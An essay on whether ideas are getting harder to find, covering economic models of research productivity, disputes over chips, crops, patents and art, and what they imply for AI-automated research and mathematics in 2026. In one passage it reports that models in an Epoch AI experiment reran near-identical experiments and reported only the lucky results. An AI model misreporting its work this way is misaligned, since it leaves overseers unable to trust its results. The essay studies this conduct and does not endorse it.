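Computer chips are the clearest example of ideas getting harder to find. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that maintaining this pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, or 8 times as much on their most conservative count of R&D spending.

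Economists often put the relationship in a more general form:

growth of A = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

- **A** is the stock of ideas, which in practice means something like total factor productivity or chip density.
- **L** is research effort.
- **θ** is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.
- **λ** is how much extra researchers add. If it is 1, doubling the researchers doubles growth. If it is less than 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
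- **β** is how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the stock grows.

If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep growth constant forever, as many growth models assume. If β is positive, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Steady growth then requires L^λ to rise as fast as A^β, so the steady growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of L.

Bloom and colleagues mostly assume that λ is 1, which could exaggerate the problem. Researchers who duplicate each other's work also lower output per researcher, without ideas being any harder to find. But this can't account for the whole decline. If λ is 3/4, the 23-fold rise in effort counts as only a 10.5-fold rise, and the fall left for harder ideas to explain is about 19-fold instead of 41-fold. Even if λ is 1/2, it is nearly 9-fold. (These sums, and those in the next paragraph, are not in the paper.)

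The value of β seems to vary widely between fields. With λ at 1, the chip figures imply a β of about 0.2, meaning each doubling of density took only about 14% more effort than the one before. Research into seed yields lost about 5% of its productivity each year while yields grew at around 1.5%. That implies a β of about 3.3, so once yields had doubled, further growth at the same rate would take roughly ten times as much effort. Chip research lost productivity faster per year, but mainly because chips improved so quickly.

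### Growth rates and absolute gains

The main objection to these results is that they depend on the units used to measure progress. Clancy's review of the evidence for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, illustrates this with American maize. Between 1980 and 2008, yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, while total agricultural research stayed roughly constant. Because yields went from about 100 bushels to about 150, their annual growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues would call this a decline in research productivity. Their critics reply that progress didn't get harder, because the same research effort kept adding the same number of bushels.

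In the equation, a constant absolute gain corresponds to a β of 1, so if we measure absolute gains, ideas are getting harder to find only if β is above 1. Measuring gains this way makes a huge difference for chips, but less for the other cases. The figures for crops come from Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which summarises the paper's results for research aimed specifically at raising yields. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the published figures.

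| Case | Rise in research effort | Growth rate per unit of effort | Absolute gain per unit of effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | down 18-fold | up about 160,000-fold |
| Major US crops, 1969–2009 | 6- to 24-fold | down 6- to 24-fold | down 3- to 13-fold |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | down 41-fold | down about 10-fold |

(For the economy, the calculation uses income per head growing at 2% a year as a stand-in for the level of productivity.)

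The critics have a good point about chips. A unit of research effort adds far more transistors than it did in 1971, so describing the change only as a decline is strange. For crops and the whole economy, research productivity falls whether it is measured by absolute gains or by growth rates. Bloom and colleagues use growth rates because theories of long-run growth are about exponential growth. They also concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

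### Patents and papers

A deeper objection is that productivity growth doesn't measure ideas. Asterisk gives the example of researchers who keep breeding better seeds that farmers don't buy. Yields would stagnate, and Bloom's method would attribute this to the researchers becoming less productive.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate the two steps by linking US firms' research spending to their patents, and their patents to their growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar rose overall between 1977 and 2017 but fell among publicly traded firms, which may be why earlier researchers saw a decline. When a firm increased its R&D by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% at the start of the period and 4.8% at the end. The link between patents and growth in sales per worker didn't weaken either, but the part of growth that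 patents don't account for declined.

The extra patents don't seem to be trivial either. Asterisk, describing a 2025 draft of the paper, reports that firms produced three times as many "breakthrough" patents per R&D dollar as in 1977. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Yet the average patent added less to a firm's stock-market value than before. Asterisk attributes this to markets, citing evidence that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones.

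That could explain some of the slowdown in the economy, but not the results for chips, because anyone can count the transistors on a chip regardless of who sells it. Patents also cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and the ideas that matter most for growth may not be patented. Their test of the link to growth also has a weakness, because it compares a firm's growth with the percentage growth of its stock of patents. The larger the stock, the more new patents a firm needs for the same percentage increase, so the link can stay steady even as the same growth takes more and more new patents.

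Another Census Bureau working paper, *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), suggests a different way for both sides to be right. In American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, the returns to R&D rose sharply, but firms also seem to have made each other's technology obsolete more quickly. Research could then pay well for each firm while adding much less to the economy as a whole.

Together these papers make it doubtful that firms get fewer ideas for their money than in the 1970s, but they don't show that steady exponential growth has become cheaper. Karnofsky's charts of acclaimed people are closer to a count of ideas than to a growth rate. In that respect patents are a better comparison for his charts than growth rates are, although most patents are far less important than Darwin's work.

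Measures of exceptional science are closer to the original puzzle, and they look worse. Cauwels and Sornette, whose work Clancy's review describes, counted notable physicists and life scientists in two reference works. As a share of population, these scientists increased from 1750 until about 1950 and then declined, though slow recognition and the growth of teams could explain some of the decline. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of Nobel Prizes in science went to discoveries published in the previous twenty years. More recently, about half have. When Patrick Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to choose the more important of two prize-winning discoveries, the scientists showed no clear preference for more recent decades after the 1940s. If the best work is about as important as it used to be, and far more people are doing science, output per scientist has fallen.

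Researchers also dispute whether papers have become less disruptive. Clancy cites Park and colleagues, who found a steady decline using a measure that scores a paper highly if later papers cite it without also citing the work it drew on. But longer reference lists would lower the scores even if papers were as original as ever, so the decline may partly reflect changes in how scientists cite. Clancy warns that citations are a noisy and sometimes biased guide to impact.

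In *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, Cowen and Southwood (2019) found that many measures of total progress were doing well while many per-person measures were slowing. Innovation as mining predicts this combination when effort grows quickly, although worse institutions could also produce it.

### How art could run out

It is less obvious why art should get harder, since people love Beethoven's Fifth for how it sounds rather than for inventing something. In *How artistic ideas could get harder to find*, Karnofsky argues from two premises. The first is that greatness is relative to an audience, so a work is greater for a group of people if they judge it greater. He guesses that the average American listener prefers Beyoncé to Beethoven, while the average historian of music considers Beethoven greater. The second is that people enjoy a work less if it is too similar to something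 they already know. Each work that an audience admires therefore rules out some of what later artists could have offered that audience.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that audiences enjoy a work less when it resembles earlier ones, and the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Karnofsky asks us to imagine a film that copies *Star Wars* with small changes, most of them improvements. He thinks we would enjoy it less than rewatching the original. He is probably right about a near copy. But there are vastly more possible films than existing ones, so the argument works only if even a much looser resemblance makes audiences enjoy a film less.

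He also points to sequels, which are usually worse than the originals even though the same people usually make them with a larger budget and can keep whatever worked the first time. New versions of software are usually better, because users want them to be useful rather than original. Karnofsky jokingly marks the claim about sequels as needing a citation. Even if it is true, luck could also explain it. Studios make sequels to films that turned out unusually well, partly through luck, so the next film would tend to disappoint even an audience that didn't care about originality.

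Karnofsky's most interesting example is *Willow*, a fantasy film that most people regard as an unremarkable mixture of older stories. He saw it as a young child, before he knew *The Lord of the Rings*, and he still instinctively thinks of it as a classic that other fantasies imitate. He also likes *The Lord of the Rings* less than most people do. This suggests that the order in which we meet works matters, but people may also be attached to whatever they loved as children. To avoid this problem, Karnofsky suggests an experiment that would show people the same two works and vary which one they believe came first and influenced the other.

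Karnofsky concedes that for specialists, who know the earlier work and enjoy seeing artists extend or subvert it, each new work also creates material for later ones, as *Romeo and Juliet* did for *West Side Story*. Muehlhauser, the admirer of Mingus, considers Captain Beefheart's album *Trout Mask Replica* brilliant, but music this adventurous sounds like garbage to most people. Karnofsky also concedes that a mass audience often doesn't know the older work or doesn't mind the borrowing. "Ice Ice Baby" was a hit despite how much it took from "Under Pressure".

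The difficulty is greatest for artists who want to impress critics with their originality and also please people who know much less. Beethoven and Shakespeare did both, and Karnofsky thinks it helped that they came early, when ideas with such wide appeal were still new.

This is more plausible than a claim that art in general is running out, but much narrower. Karnofsky's answer to where today's Beethoven's Fifth is would be the music of *Star Wars*, which is orchestral, complex, popular and well reviewed. If he is right, composers can still write that kind of music but can't get Beethoven's reputation for it, which is hard to distinguish from the bad taste hypothesis. The shortage also depends on what people remember. *Willow* can seem fresh to a child who has never encountered hobbits, but a physicist who forgot Newton's laws and found them again would not improve our knowledge.

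The mechanisms are so different that there is no reason to expect art and science to run out of ideas at the same rate. They do seem to decline together in Karnofsky's adjusted charts, and he counts the similarity as evidence against blaming the decline on critics. But both lines turn down only after he divides them by the same index of effective population, so the charts give little reason to think that art and science share a rate of decline or a cause.

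## What does the puzzle imply for research done by AI?

If ideas get harder to find, a fixed number of researchers will make slower and slower progress, even in a society with an excellent culture. In *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, Karnofsky therefore expects science and some kinds of art to stagnate by default. He sees three main ways to avoid this: a larger population, a larger share of people with a fair chance of becoming innovators, and AI.

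Karnofsky thinks people who worry about stagnation are too interested in reforming culture and institutions, which he calls "smaller potatoes". Lowering barriers for people in poor countries, or for women in fields dominated by men, could bring in many more innovators, but the share of people with a fair chance can't rise above 100%. In the long run, only a growing population or something with a similar effect can keep up the pace of innovation. Advanced AI could have that effect, and he thinks it could cause an explosion in innovation.

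### Credit and copyright

The mining hypothesis also changes how much credit innovators deserve. If somebody else would eventually have had a similar idea, the innovator only made it available sooner. Karnofsky suggests that being far ahead of one's time should perhaps count as a miss, because an idea that sat unused for decades could have come later with little loss. He guesses that a Shakespeare born today would at best have a career like the screenwriter Aaron Sorkin's.

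Karnofsky thinks copyright gives artists too much control just for being first. Scientists can build on most of each other's ideas without paying royalties, but a novelist who borrows someone else's characters is stuck in a low-status genre and can't sell the result. He would protect a work for long enough to make it worth producing, then let anyone publish a sequel or prequel as long as they credited the original. He expects this to produce more art that is both accessible and new, since the author of a space opera could openly extend *Star Wars* instead of carefully avoiding it.

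Karnofsky's support for looser copyright is in tension with his view that sequels are usually worse than the originals. The owners of *Star Wars* already have the freedom he wants for everyone, and he finds everything after the first three works lacklustre. Looser copyright might still help by letting many more people try, and *West Side Story* shows that a borrowed plot can result in excellent work. Works already out of copyright could be used to check how often this happens, but Karnofsky doesn't look at them.

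### How long a surge lasts

The equation for producing ideas, growth of A = θ · L^λ · A^(−β), shows how much difference more researchers would make. The illustrative cases below assume λ = 1, β = 3 and initial growth of 1.5% a year. A β of 3 is close to the figure for seed yields.

Keeping growth at 1.5% requires research effort to grow three times as fast, at 4.5% a year, which is about how fast American research effort grew between the 1930s and the 2000s. At that rate, the number of researchers would have to double about every 15 years and be about 90 times as large after a century, which no human population can sustain for long.

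If effort stops growing, progress continues but slows down. After t years, the growth rate is

g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t)

where g₀ is the initial rate. Growth therefore halves after 1/(3 × 0.015) years, or about 22. After a century it is below 0.3%.

Now suppose effort suddenly increases tenfold and then stays at the new level. Growth jumps to 15%, but it falls by half in just over two years and is back to 1.5% in 20. Other jumps follow the same pattern:

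| Jump in effort | Growth just afterwards | Years until growth returns to 1.5% | Stock of ideas by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 3% | 11 | 1.3 times as large |
| 10-fold | 15% | 20 | 2.2 times as large |
| 100-fold | 150% | 22 | 4.6 times as large |

Growth returns to 1.5% within about 22 years, however large the jump, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but the world keeps the extra ideas.

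A reform that made every researcher twice as productive would double θ, which has the same effect in the equation as doubling the number of researchers. A one-time increase in the share of people with a fair chance would also act like an increase in the number of researchers. The benefits of reform would last as long as those of adding researchers, so Karnofsky's low opinion of reform depends on how much it could achieve. He may well be right that the number of researchers can be multiplied more than their productivity can, but the equation doesn't show this.

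### AI that improves AI

AI could increase research effort once, as in the cases above, or it could keep increasing it by improving itself. Suppose research effort rises in proportion to A, so that L = cA for some constant c. The equation becomes

growth of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, growth stays constant, and if λ is smaller, growth slows despite the feedback. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the feedback only delays the halving of growth from 22 years to 33.

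AI software, meaning the algorithms and training methods that determine how much a given set of chips can do, is the best candidate for acceleration. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) analysed what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI research. They use r for the number of times software doubles in efficiency or capability when cumulative research on it doubles. With λ at 1, r is 1/β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

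Their calculations show how much the pace of progress depends on r. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next ones take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Even then, AI might make about as much relative progress in the first year as it was making per year when they wrote.

To estimate r, they relied mainly on work by the research group Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with the growth of research effort in several areas of computing. In computer vision, for example, Epoch counted the authors of relevant papers. The last column below follows from Eth and Davidson's formula:

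| Area | Central estimate of r | Each doubling compared with the last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 39% shorter |

Eth and Davidson consider the computer vision estimate the most relevant, but its range of 0.8 to 2.4 is consistent with either acceleration or slowdown. They raise their best guess for AI software to between 1 and 4 because the estimates leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run.

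These figures put AI software closer to chips than to seeds. The chip figures from Bloom and colleagues imply a β of about 0.2, or an r of 5. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of r of about 5 for the chips used in AI. In both fields, progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if progress increases research effort quickly enough.

### Experiments and other weak links

The historical estimates come from a time when researchers had more computing power every year. That let them run more and larger experiments, and also find algorithms that work only at scales nobody had tried before. With a fixed number of chips, they would have to keep looking for ideas at scales they had already explored. Eth and Davidson therefore cut their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance that software progress accelerates at 30% to 60%, assuming hardware stays fixed and people don't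 intervene.

Suppose research needs computing power for experiments as well as AI labour, and that when computing power is fixed, effort in the feedback equation rises only with the square root of A. Growth then accelerates only if λ/β is above 2, rather than 1. If extra AI labour becomes nearly useless without more experiments, no realistic ratio is high enough.

More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. AI researchers could also design better experiments and learn more from small ones. Training new models takes time, but Eth and Davidson point out that this needn't stop the process. If the first training run takes two months and each run takes 75% as long as the last, any number of runs will fit into eight months. Developers would, however, have to use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training.

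Charles Jones, an economist who helped write the paper by Bloom and colleagues, thinks similar bottlenecks will limit the effect of AI on the whole economy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. Large gains will not come until machines can do nearly all such tasks.

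Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure this with American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They found that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers have. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people to machines that keep getting better. According to a summary of their work from Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, automation accounts for about half of past growth, and explosive growth is possible but with a delay of about 75 years.

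The delay depends on how soon machines can do the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider, and argues for at least 30% because automation will come sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Both sides could be partly right, because AI software could improve very quickly while the time needed to build factories, run clinical trials and get permits slows the wider economy.

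### Mathematics

Mathematics has fewer such bottlenecks, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can often check it. The burst has also been most dramatic there. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics.

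In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined OpenAI's October release, in which a model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372. The model fully solved about 63% of those and proved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model wasn't just searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at only $100 to $1,000 per result.

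The mining hypothesis predicts a burst like this when research effort suddenly increases, but so does the same equation with β = 0, in which ideas never get harder to find. Growth then stays high if β is zero and fades if β is positive. Six months is too short to tell which will happen, especially while the models are still improving.

The burst doesn't show that mathematical ideas had been getting harder to find before AI arrived, either. Some problems may have stayed open because few mathematicians worked on them. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of Paul Erdős's questions changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had updated the list. AI may also provide better researchers, not just more of them. In Alexander's forager model, AI would reach the distant ground almost immediately,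 because once trained it doesn't need a decade to learn what others have discovered.

Even a future slowdown on djbinder's list would be ambiguous. At the recent pace, the remaining 68 problems would last only about 13 months, so progress on the list will eventually stop even if mathematics as a whole doesn't slow down. A better test would record how much computing power each result takes and whether mathematicians keep finding new problems that are just as important. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that preprint submissions have doubled in some areas within a year, but counting papers isn't enough because their value is hard to measure.

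Mathematics is evidence against one simple version of the bad taste hypothesis, because whether a problem has been solved doesn't depend on critics' opinions, as the reputation of an overrated old symphony can. But critics help decide which problems become famous, so the list still measures importance partly by reputation.

### AI companies

The evidence from AI companies is mixed. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, although AI was taking over some parts of the work, with people still involved. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

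These accounts may be compatible. If AI research is getting harder, Google could need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate, as in the case where effort grows 4.5% a year to sustain 1.5% growth. Mining predicts this kind of steady progress. But a simpler explanation is that in October AI was still too limited to speed up the whole process, so Google's steady pace is weak evidence for mining.

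METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

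Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. You would expect this if ideas in AI weren't getting harder to find, but also if they were and research effort was growing fast enough to hide it. To tell which was true, METR would need to know how much effective research effort had increased, including the work done by AI.

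*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The best result achieved only 15% of the paper's improvement after an adjustment for slower training. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments and reported the lucky results. Newer models that had probably seen the paper still failed to match it, so carrying out the idea was difficult as well as finding it.

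### Music better than Beethoven's

Karnofsky expects AI to do even more for art. In his reply to readers, he imagines beings 50 to 100 years from now looking back on our time and saying that AI gave them a practically unlimited supply of music that beats Beethoven's by almost any standard.

If he is right, there must be an enormous amount of great music left that people can't find, or can't find quickly. This is compatible with the mining explanation, since a deposit can be both huge and hard to reach. But it weakens the claim that Beethoven succeeded because he came early, unless the advantage was mostly in reputation or in ideas that were easy for a human to find.

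Audiences are a separate limit. If people tire of works that resemble what they know, a large amount of excellent music could quickly leave little that sounds new to them. AI might get around this by composing for each listener individually, based on what that person has already heard. Critics might never hear this music, even if it was as good as Beethoven's, and Murray's method would miss it because nobody would write an encyclopaedia entry about it.

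Blind comparisons are a better way to judge such music than acclaim. Listeners would hear unfamiliar pieces by people and by AI without knowing which was which, so Beethoven's fame couldn't influence them. The results would still depend on the choice of listeners and music. A convincing imitation of Beethoven might win because it sounds good, even if it added nothing new, and a short extract can't show whether a composer can write a coherent symphony. If several kinds of listener preferred AI's music, and the works were complete and original, that would be good evidence of quality. It wouldn't settle whether critics would rank the music above Beethoven's, because they would know who or what had written it.
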